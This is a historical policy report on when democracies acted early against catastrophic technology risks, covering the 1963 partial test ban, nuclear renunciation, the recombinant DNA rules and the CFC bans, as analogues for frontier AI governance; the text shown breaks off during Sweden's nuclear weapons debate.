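# When democracies acted early against catastrophic technology risks, and whether those conditions hold for frontier AI

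## What counts as acting early, and what might make it possible

A catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology will cause national or global harm that is hard to reverse. Democratic governments have several times restricted such technologies before the worst harm occurred. The main cases fall between the 1950s and the 1990s: the 1963 ban on most nuclear test explosions, several states' decisions to give up nuclear weapons programmes, the American renunciation of biological weapons, the early rules on recombinant DNA (DNA that laboratories splice together from different organisms), and the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer.

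Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which some researchers regard as a catastrophic risk. People debating frontier AI already use the older cases as templates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and others have in effect asked for a moratorium like those that geneticists once proposed (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*).

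### Three dates and a measure of scope

Early action is a binding restriction that a government adopts before most of the feared harm has occurred. Whether a case qualifies depends on three dates: the first credible public warning, the first binding restriction, and when serious harm occurred or people expected it. Speed is the time from warning to restriction, and earliness is the time from restriction to harm, so a government can respond slowly to a warning and still act early if the harm comes late enough.

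Dating a warning takes some judgement. The warning about recombinant DNA is easy to date. In June 1973 a majority at a research conference in New Hampshire voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and the co-chairs wrote the letter (Singer and Soll, 1973). For CFCs, the warning was a 1974 paper by the chemists Mario Molina and F. S. Rowland. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) traces the ozone hypothesis to that paper in *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). Alarm about nuclear fallout built up over successive tests. It was certainly public by May 1955, when five governments opened talks on ending the tests, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

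People began warning about the spread of nuclear weapons soon after the bomb was built. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of excerpts by several authors, describes a common belief by 1946 that any future major war would be atomic, and a serious American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The earliest warning was about biological weapons, as governments had already agreed to prohibit germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

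A restriction counts as early action only if it is binding. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment because of "potential rather than demonstrated risk" (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes compliance as universal. The deferral was restraint, meaning a decision not to develop, test, make or use a technology that is within reach, but it was voluntary. Binding rules came on 23 June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, applied its guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976).

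Oregon acted against CFCs before the federal government did. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Prohibition on sale or promotion* (2021) sets 1 March 1977 as the last day for selling most sprays with CFC propellants, and federal agencies issued a national ban on 17 March 1978. For biological weapons, the date is 25 November 1969, when the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) conveyed President Richard Nixon's decision to the government. The Geneva Protocol was older, but it dealt with use in war, and the United States had not ratified it. The international convention against biological weapons was signed on 10 April 1972, according to the Nixon Library's guide to the president's files, *chemical biological warfare* (2023). The nuclear programmes have no single date because each government decided for itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force from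 1970, comes closest to a common date.

The date of harm is the hardest to establish, partly because a restriction that works leaves no harm to date. John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 that ten, fifteen or twenty nations might have a nuclear capacity by 1964, and later spoke of as many as 25 by the 1970s. Only nine countries had nuclear weapons in 2023. The feared accidents with recombinant DNA also have no date. Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause, wrote in 2008 that 33 years of experiments had passed "without reported incident" (quoted on the blog Evilutionary Biologist, 2008). He added that the fear had largely faded after biologists learned that species exchange DNA in nature. The danger was probably smaller than it had looked, so the clean record is weak evidence that the rules prevented accidents.

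With fallout and CFCs, some harm came before the restriction. By the time of the test ban, radioactive debris had reached every region of the world, and the treaty could only limit further fallout. Scientists discovered the seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, seven years after the American aerosol ban. A 1989 assessment found that winter ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by three to five percent between 1969 and 1986, and some of that loss may have occurred before the warning. Both cases still meet the definition, but only if most of the harm was still to come.

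A restriction can come early but cover very little, so assessing it also requires measuring how much of the activity it stopped. In the mid-1970s, for example, spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption, and a ban on CFC aerosols cut that use by about 95 percent, eliminating nearly half of total consumption. But use in refrigeration, foams and solvents then grew so fast that by 1985, according to the EPA, the country was using more CFCs than before 1974. Controls on the wider trade came only with the Montreal Protocol, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) dates to 16 September 1987, with entry into force on 1 January 1989.

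The other cases also have gaps. The test ban permitted underground explosions if no debris crossed a border, and EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes that underground testing increased afterwards. France and China never signed and kept testing, according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA applied only to research with NIH support, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) points out, so a private company could lawfully ignore them. Nixon's decision went furthest, giving up every method of biological warfare, lethal or incapacitating, and keeping only defensive research. But that research included any study of offensive agents needed for defence, and the United States kept its chemical weapons.

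| Case | First credible public warning | First binding restriction | Serious harm, actual or expected | What the restriction covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | By May 1955 | Treaty signed 5 August 1963, in force 10 October 1963 | Already under way; more expected with each test | Tests in the air, in space and under water |
| National nuclear weapons programmes | 1945–46 | National decisions on various dates; treaty of 1968, in force 1970 | Rapid spread expected by 1964 or the 1970s; it did not happen | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by states without them |
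| Biological weapons | By 1925 | US decision of 25 November 1969; convention signed 10 April 1972 | Expected in a future war, with no date | Use and offensive programmes |
| Recombinant DNA | June 1973 | 23 June 1976 | Possible from the first experiments; no reported incident by 2008 | NIH-supported experiments: a ban on some, containment for the rest |
| CFCs | 1974 | Oregon, 1 March 1977; United States, 17 March 1978 | Antarctic ozone hole discovered in 1985; some loss before that | Propellants in most spray cans |

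By these dates, the first restriction took about three years for recombinant DNA and CFCs, at least eight for nuclear testing and more than four decades for biological weapons. The cases mostly concern the United States and its allies. All five ended in some restriction, so they don't show how often similar warnings led to none.

### Five candidate conditions

Explanations of these cases keep returning to five conditions. Several can hold at once, and how much each contributed is a matter of dispute.

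- A cheap substitute is another way to get most of the benefit of the restricted technology at a tolerable cost. In 1977 sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less than sprays with them, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, or CPSC (1977).
- Industry acceptance is support for regulation, or an end of resistance to it, among the firms that would have to comply. Many aerosol makers switched propellants before the federal ban took effect: EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) puts releases from sprays at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977.
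- Elite consensus is broad agreement among senior officials, legislators and experts that a risk needs a restriction. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and bring it to several governments.
- A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that moves a known risk up the political agenda, as the discovery of the ozone hole did.
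- A security argument is a case that restraint leaves the country safer. Its strongest form is securitization, in which leaders present an issue as a threat to national survival that justifies exceptional measures.

A focusing event can lead to early action only if it falls short of the feared catastrophe, because any restriction that follows the catastrophe itself is late by definition. The useful events are small or partial harms that make a larger one believable.

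A leader can use security arguments to justify either banning a technology or building it first. Rosenthal and Stern (2019), in a chapter that AI Safety Fundamentals excerpts, argue that a state has no incentive to acquire nuclear weapons if its security needs are met without them, and they give NATO and the American alliance with Japan as examples. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), in the same collection, treats military usefulness as decisive, because no government wants to give up a weapon that might win a war.

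Encryption is not a catastrophic technology, but its history shows how controls can collapse when industry acceptance and elite consensus fail. Vermeer describes how American security officials, worried about losing foreign intelligence, reached an agreement with academics around 1979 on reviewing cryptography research. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption products for two decades. As banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption and software firms lost sales abroad, the agreement with academics fell apart. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The government lifted most of the export restrictions within a few years.

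### Why democracy could help, and why it could hinder

A free press can carry a warning beyond the specialists and officials who first hear it. The recombinant DNA letter came out of a meeting in June 1973, and by 27 October The Spectator (1973), a British weekly for general readers, had described it. Independent scientists can also say things inconvenient to a government or an industry without asking permission. American agencies committed to phasing out CFC sprays in response to a September 1976 National Academy of Sciences report that upheld the ozone theory.

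Elections give legislators a reason to respond to worried voters, and a federal system gives those voters more than one legislature to appeal to. Oregon became the first state to ban fluorocarbon sprays by law, according to the Oregon Secretary of State, while the federal government was still drafting its rules. Citizens can also go directly to regulators. The CPSC opened its own proceeding on fluorocarbons after granting an outside petition. Citizens can also go to court, where a judge can order an agency to apply a law it would rather not apply.

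Most of these openings are equally available to opponents of restriction. Organised interests have an advantage when a restriction's costs are concentrated and its benefits are widely spread, as with the aerosol ban. According to the CPSC's announcement, the EPA estimated that the industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year, a few cents at a time. Manufacturers therefore had much more reason to lobby than consumers did. Courts don't reliably support restrictions either, and free-speech cases helped to bring down the encryption controls.

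Democracies also have many veto points. In 1976 the Senate rejected an amendment to ban fluorocarbon sprays by 64 votes to 28 (League of Conservation Voters, *Aerosol Sprays*, 1976). Regulators had imposed a similar ban under other laws by March 1978, so the vote delayed a ban but did not prevent one. Treaties are more vulnerable to a veto because in the United States they need the Senate's consent. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said he hoped the Senate would affirm the new policy. The Office of the Historian notes that the Senate ratified neither the Geneva Protocol nor the biological weapons convention during his first term.

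Short terms of office make it harder to act on harms that are decades away. Oregon's legislators worked from estimates that the ozone layer would shrink by 13 percent by 2014 and that ozone would keep falling until 1990 even if production stopped at once (findings in Oregon Revised Statutes, 2023). Few could expect to be in office when the benefit arrived, but they passed the law anyway, perhaps because spray cans were easy to do without.

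None of this proves that democracies are better at acting early, because that would require a comparison with other kinds of government. The little comparative evidence in these cases suggests some common ground between democracies and the Soviet Union, which signed the test ban on the same day as the United States and Britain. Soviet scientists also joined the consensus at Asilomar, the 1975 conference in California where biologists agreed on how recombinant DNA research could resume.

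## 1954 to 1963: radioactive fallout, public protest and the partial test ban

The 1963 test ban grew out of alarm about radioactive fallout, the debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. Some of it lands near the test site, and the rest mixes with water in the atmosphere and falls in rain, sometimes on another continent. According to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), two components of fallout, caesium-137 and strontium-90, did not exist before the bomb. Caesium spreads fairly evenly through the body. Strontium behaves like calcium, so it collects in bone, where its radiation can cause cancer.

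Milk was the main route to American children. Rain carried strontium onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and the strontium passed into their milk along with the calcium. Growing bones and teeth then took up both. Half of any quantity of strontium-90 remains after 28 years, and the body sheds it slowly: the spine loses less than 8 percent a year and teeth lose none. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, found that the amount in a tooth was simply proportional to the amount in the child's diet:

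strontium in tooth = K × strontium in milk (both per gram of calcium)

The front baby teeth of bottle-fed children had 0.63 times as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as the milk they drank, so milk with 10 picocuries per gram of calcium produced teeth with about 6.3. (A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, an older unit of radioactivity.) Strontium-90 in milk in St. Louis, Missouri, rose from almost none before 1950 to a monthly peak of 38 picocuries in June 1963.

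### From Bikini to the moratorium

On 28 February 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, not the expected 8, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. The explosion contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one crewman's death.

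The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium in food. Adlai Stevenson made fallout an issue in the 1956 presidential campaign. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing too, partly because it made the United States look warlike. But the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and senior Pentagon officials believed that testing kept the country ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 tests in the atmosphere.

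Scientists outside the government began to organise against nuclear testing. After giving a speech at Washington University in St. Louis in 1957, the chemist Linus Pauling worked with two faculty members, Edward Condon and Barry Commoner, to draft a petition against the tests. It had 9,235 scientists' signatures when he took it to the United Nations in January 1958. Commoner then helped to found the Committee for Nuclear Information, which set out to give the public facts about fallout and let people draw their own conclusions. Its 185 charter members included 36 doctors, 12 ministers and rabbis, and 93 women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

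In 1958 the US Public Health Service reported on milk from five cities, and milk from St. Louis, the committee's home city, had the most strontium-90. The service called the level safe because drinking such milk for a lifetime would give a person only about a quarter of the permitted exposure. This judgment assumed that radiation does no harm below some threshold. Many physicists thought the evidence for a threshold was weak, and the prevailing view today is that risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero.

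The moratorium came out of rivalry between governments as much as protest. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which put Washington under great pressure to respond. Eisenhower's science advisers had just concluded that a ban would leave the United States ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon. That summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to testing.

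All three powers rushed through some last tests and then stopped from November 1958 until September 1961. France, which had made no such commitment, held its first test in February 1960. The moratorium rested on no signed agreement, so this report classes it as restraint, not early action. It was also fragile. In July 1961 a Gallup poll found that Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. It then announced a 50-megaton explosion and carried it out on 30 October, despite a UN General Assembly resolution urging it not to. President John F. Kennedy had already ordered underground tests, and he resumed atmospheric ones in April 1962. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that the nuclear powers held a record 178 tests that year.

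### What the baby teeth could show in time

The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey is the best-known evidence from the protest years, but the dates suggest that it played a smaller role in the treaty than popular accounts often claim. An essay in The Appendix, for example, says that the effort ultimately persuaded Kennedy to sign.

The idea came from the biochemist Herman Kalckar, who pointed out in *Nature* in August 1958 that baby teeth record the strontium in a child's surroundings around the time of birth. Bone samples were scarce and came mostly from autopsies, whereas every child sheds teeth. The Committee for Nuclear Information started collecting teeth that December under the physician Louise Reiss, with a grant from the Public Health Service and a goal of 50,000 teeth a year. The work was somewhat urgent because children were then shedding teeth that had formed before the first hydrogen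 bombs. The survey's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, called these teeth irreplaceable.

Parents filled in a card for each tooth, and donors received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Volunteer dentists checked the roots and looked for cavities and fillings. The organisers sorted the teeth by year, pooled samples from each year and sent them to a commercial laboratory in New Jersey. Washington University's dental school opened its own laboratory for the work in 1961. The survey ran until about 1970 and collected some 320,000 teeth, of which about 100,000 were never used, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. The survey measured only exposure, and nobody tracked whether the children fell ill.

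*Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, November 1961) reported the first results, from 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960. Teeth and bone took up strontium in the same ratio, so teeth could be used to estimate levels in bone. Children born in 1954 had far more strontium-90 in their teeth than children born in 1951. A second paper followed in April 1963. According to Rytömaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*, the two papers covered children born from 1949 to 1957.

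Children lose their front teeth at about seven, so the method had a delay of about seven years. The figure most quoted now, a fifty-fold rise in strontium between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, appears in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. The 1963 children did not shed those teeth until around 1970, so nobody could have had that figure when the Senate voted. Missouri Encyclopedia reports that the survey announced a thirty-fold increase in 1963. This is hard to reconcile with Rosenthal's later figures, in which front teeth from 1957 births had about six times the level of teeth from 1952–54. Milk showed changes much sooner, with readings in St. Louis rising by about a third between January and October 1959.

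American policy also began to change before the survey had any results. Eisenhower announced his halt to testing in August 1958, four months before the first tooth arrived, which is inconsistent with Missouri Encyclopedia's suggestion that the survey probably contributed to his decision. Kennedy had supported a test ban since 1956, and he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961, two months before Reiss's paper. The survey could still have helped in 1963, when Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented its findings to the Senate in support of the treaty. The story that Kennedy telephoned Louise Reiss at home to discuss the research rests on her son's recollection.

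### Deaths from fallout, and how early the treaty came

No one can tell whether fallout caused a particular cancer, so most estimates of deaths multiply the estimated radiation dose to a population by a risk per unit of dose. That risk figure comes largely from studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. The results depend heavily on the assumption that risk stays proportional to dose even when doses are very small.

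A 2001 study by the National Cancer Institute and the Centers for Disease Control tentatively put American deaths from fallout at more than 11,000. According to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), this figure counts only cancers from radiation outside the body, and most of them trace to tests outside Nevada, including Soviet and British ones. Closing the Nevada site would therefore have spared Americans only part of the harm, and to prevent the rest, the United States had to stop its Pacific tests and get other governments to stop theirs. IEER adds about 2,500 deaths from thyroid cancer, assuming that 5 percent of some 50,000 cases are fatal. The economist Keith Meyers instead traced deaths to contaminated milk that people drank far from the test site, according to World BEYOND War's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew*.

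Worldwide estimates are much larger. *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025) estimates that atmospheric testing will eventually cause at least two million cancer deaths, a quarter of which have already happened. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* quotes Tilman Ruff, a contributor to *Is it Safe?*, as expecting a similar number of deaths from heart attacks and strokes. The collective dose to humanity was about 30 million person-sieverts (the average dose multiplied by the number of people), so two million deaths implies one for every 15 person-sieverts. Nearly everyone received a tiny dose, which is where the assumption that risk is proportional to dose matters most.

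That dose figure appears in Körblein's *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing* (2023), which uses a different method. Körblein compared infant mortality with its long-term trend and found an excess of about 569,000 deaths in the United States and 559,000 in five European countries. Körblein advises caution about the results. This caution is warranted because anything else that slowed the fall in infant deaths in those years could produce a similar excess. The evidence is more direct near the test sites, where doses were higher. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality* (2026) found that the risk of dying from cancer around the Soviet site in Kazakhstan rose by 0.9 percent for every 10 millisieverts.

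These estimates make it harder to call the treaty early. Most of the deaths may still be to come, but they will result largely from explosions before the treaty, and no later restriction could prevent them. Strontium in St. Louis milk peaked in June 1963, weeks before the signing. The treaty was early only relative to the tests the three powers would otherwise have held. The head of the tooth laboratory later estimated that if testing had continued at the 1962 rate until the end of 1965, one-year-olds in St. Louis would have absorbed a hundred times as much strontium as before. By that estimate the treaty prevented a good deal of harm, but it is a weaker example of early action than its reputation suggests.

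### Why the talks on a full ban failed

For most of the period from 1958 to 1963, negotiators sought a ban on all tests, including those underground. Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and scientists could not always tell the two apart with the instruments of the time. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

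Bad data made underground tests seem harder to tell from earthquakes than they were. After a series of underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that far more Soviet earthquakes would resemble explosions than the Geneva experts had supposed. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years. Meanwhile, Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a country violating a ban could muffle an explosion, perhaps to a tenth of its normal seismic signal. The physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, conceded that the theory was sound.

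The two sides then haggled over how many inspections to allow each year. The American figure of 20 was based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

| Period | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1961 | About 20 a year | About 3 |
| Late 1961 | About 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Willing to set the issue aside | None |

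By early 1963 the two sides were only two or three inspections a year apart, though Burr and Montford doubt that agreeing on a number would have been enough, since the sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called inspection a cover for spying. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was in a relatively weak position. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union.

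The deadlock was broken by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Each side could already monitor the air, the sea and space with its own equipment, so a ban limited to those places needed no inspectors, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) explains. Even John McCone, Strauss's successor at the AEC, who wanted to protect testing, had urged the government in January 1959 to ban atmospheric tests and keep underground ones. The secretary of state thought the idea politically impossible, but Eisenhower made a similar offer that April, as did Kennedy and Macmillan in September 1961 and August 1962. Khrushchev refused each time and held out for a full ban until 2 July 1963, when he accepted the limited one in a speech in East Berlin. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and finished ten days later.

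Underground testing was the substitute for atmospheric testing. It cost more, and in 1961 the techniques were still immature. When Kennedy ordered a resumption of testing that September, he wanted the first shot to be larger than the Soviet Union's, which was over 100 kilotons, but it yielded only 2.6 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission kept working on its underground techniques, partly in case atmospheric tests were banned. In July 1962 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy that under a limited ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

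### Winning over the Joint Chiefs and the Senate

The treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and the administration believed it would lose the vote if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, testified against the treaty. In April 1963 the Chiefs had told McNamara that the country needed "an energetic test program in all environments" to achieve or keep nuclear superiority. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, was still questioning an atmospheric ban on 9 July, when Kennedy told him the matter was settled.

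In Moscow, American negotiators insisted on a clause allowing a country to withdraw if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject endangered its supreme interests. They did so because the White House thought senators would demand a way out if China began testing.

On 12 August, a week after the signing, the Chiefs gave their support on four conditions, known as the safeguards:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests;
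- continued support for the weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it;
- better monitoring of other countries' nuclear activities.

Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who had been on the delegation to Moscow, later described this as a high price. The third safeguard alone kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff on standby until 1993 and cost $1.6 billion to $3 billion in total. Industry acceptance usually refers to private firms, but the weapons laboratories were in a similar position because a ban threatened their work. The safeguards promised them more money and a long programme of tests.

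Teller and the far right of the Republican Party attacked the treaty anyway. But for five years one of Teller's main arguments had been that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing underground, and this treaty allowed underground tests. Opponents could still claim that the United States needed to test in the atmosphere too, but that was hard to argue once the Joint Chiefs had accepted the loss of atmospheric tests.

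Kennedy thought he needed strong public support to win the Senate's approval. He went on television on 26 July, the day after the talks ended, and called the agreement "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race". He sought bipartisan support for ratification and lobbied doubtful Republicans. Burr and Montford also credit activists' years of campaigning, and report that the treaty had wide public approval by the time of the vote. In July 1961, by contrast, a two-to-one majority had favoured testing, although the questions were different, and a person could support both underground tests and a ban on fallout.

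The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. If 15 of the 80 had voted the other way, it would have failed.

### Protest, Cuba, proliferation or low cost

Historians explain the treaty by public protest, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, fear that more countries would get the bomb, or how little it restricted the military. On 27 August 1962 the Americans and the British gave the Soviet Union two draft treaties, one banning all tests and one allowing tests underground. Eleven months later the three governments agreed on the limited ban but not the full one. Protest, the missile crisis and fear of proliferation gave governments reasons to want either treaty, so they cannot explain why only one succeeded. The two differences that mattered were that the limited ban required no inspectors and let the military keep testing underground.

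Those two advantages are hard to separate. In April 1963 the Chiefs stated that they opposed any halt to testing, however good the inspections, which suggests that the military drawbacks of a ban mattered in their own right. That June, Kennedy's advisers hesitated to publish their latest draft of a full ban because they feared the Chiefs would criticise it before Congress.

The ban required little sacrifice from either side, but that does not explain its timing, because Khrushchev could have had much the same deal in 1961 or 1962. The missile crisis probably helped change his mind. Both leaders came out of it wanting to reduce tensions, and in December 1962 Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections. But the talks that followed failed, and he did not accept a limited ban until nine months after the crisis.

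China may account for more of the delay. By the summer of 1963 the Soviet Union and China were quarrelling bitterly, and their representatives were meeting in Moscow at about the same time as the test ban negotiators. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people who refused to cooperate. Kennedy also feared China and the spread of nuclear weapons. He told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials did not expect the treaty to do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. McNamara thought even a full ban would not be enough, and some of Kennedy's advisers merely "believed it was worth a try".

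Protest is the hardest of the four to assess, because Burr and Montford's documents come from government files, where officials naturally focus on missiles, allies and China. Even so, public opinion comes up often. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared "moral isolation" if testing went on, Kennedy worried that someone would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada, and Khrushchev argued that a limited ban met the demands of world opinion. Protest did not save the moratorium in 1961, but it helps explain why governments kept returning to the subject and why they banned the kind of test that put strontium in milk. According to Kimball and Boese, public pressure for a full ban eased once the fallout stopped, as one would expect if most people had been worried about their health rather than the arms race.

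Security was part of the case for a ban throughout. McNamara told colleagues in April 1963 that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one. He persuaded the president, but elite consensus came only after the treaty had been narrowed enough for the Joint Chiefs to accept and the safeguards had compensated them for the restrictions that remained.

### Testing after the treaty

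The treaty did much to reduce fallout but very little to slow the arms race. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never again tested in the atmosphere. France and China, which did not join, did so until 1974 and 1980 respectively, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, about a year after the Senate vote. The superpowers kept testing underground for almost three decades. Of the 2,069 nuclear tests that Casey-Maslen and Østern count between 1945 and 2017, three-quarters were underground, though these accounted for less than a fifth of the total explosive force.

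Most of the nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s, and in 1996 governments concluded a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents still argued that nobody could verify it, although monitoring had improved so much that experts expected to detect any explosion above one kiloton. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted that the treaty had still not entered into force thirty years after Clinton signed it. It has 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

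In late 2026 a voluntary moratorium is again in place, and it is under strain. In autumn 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy conducts nuclear tests, and that the order might have meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Russia also threatened to resume testing, and in August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

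The argument that a country would give up little militarily by not testing still applies, at least for the United States. Experts told Losey (2025) in *Experts* that if Washington resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up with what the Americans already know. Teller's point about muffled explosions is also still relevant. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* on 1 October 2026 that the United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect the kind of hidden test it suspects China of conducting.

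## 1955 to 1975: democracies that gave up their nuclear weapons programmes

The 1963 test ban limited how countries could test nuclear weapons, but not whether they could have them. In the 1950s, several democracies were inclined to acquire them. Sweden, Switzerland and Australia each kept the option open for years before giving it up, and Sweden went furthest towards building a weapon.

### What Sweden built

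Within weeks of Hiroshima, Swedish commanders asked the new National Defence Research Institute (FOA) what the country could do with nuclear technology (Jonter 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*). Sweden belonged to no alliance and planned to stay neutral in a war, so it expected to face any Soviet invasion alone. In 1949 FOA divided the work with AB Atomenergi, a government-controlled company developing civilian nuclear power. FOA would study the weapon, while the company would build reactors and fuel plants designed so that they could be used to make bombs if parliament later decided to.

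This plan depended on using a reactor with heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen), because such a reactor can run on natural uranium. Sweden had large deposits of low-grade ore, so it could avoid buying uranium abroad, which strict American export controls made difficult. Some of the uranium turns into plutonium in the reactor, and a reprocessing plant can separate out the plutonium for a bomb. FOA's goal was 100 tactical (battlefield) weapons, to be carried by Swedish-built attack aircraft.

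Accounts differ on how close Sweden came to building a bomb. Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, used declassified FOA files to date its latent capability, the technical ability to begin making weapons, to 1955. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, says everything was in place by the late 1950s. That seems to overstate Sweden's progress, because even in 1968 it had no reprocessing plant and no assured supply of heavy water, and its aircraft needed further work before they could carry a bomb. FOA used about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in its whole history, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. A 1965 military estimate put the cost of 100 weapons at 1,950 million kronor, including aircraft and testing, and the time from decision to production at five and a half years.

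### A governing party that kept postponing

Public debate in Sweden began in 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, called for nuclear weapons. The Conservatives soon agreed with him, but the governing Social Democrats split. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first wanted the bomb. His foreign minister, Östen Undén, thought it might provoke a preventive Soviet strike. The party's women's federation, under Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent of the bomb.

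In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to put off the decision until 1958. He argued that scientists did not yet know enough and that a Swedish bomb would complicate disarmament talks. Thorsson replied that her federation would publicly oppose the bomb, and she and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, left the meeting in protest. The board accepted the delay.

By 1958 FOA had drawn up two programmes, one for building nuclear weapons and one for protecting Sweden against other countries' weapons. Parliament funded only the second, but FOA went on studying weapon design and production costs. Jonter concludes that the government used the term "protection research" to escape criticism. Supporters of the bomb could accept this arrangement because the technical work continued, and opponents because nobody had decided to build anything.

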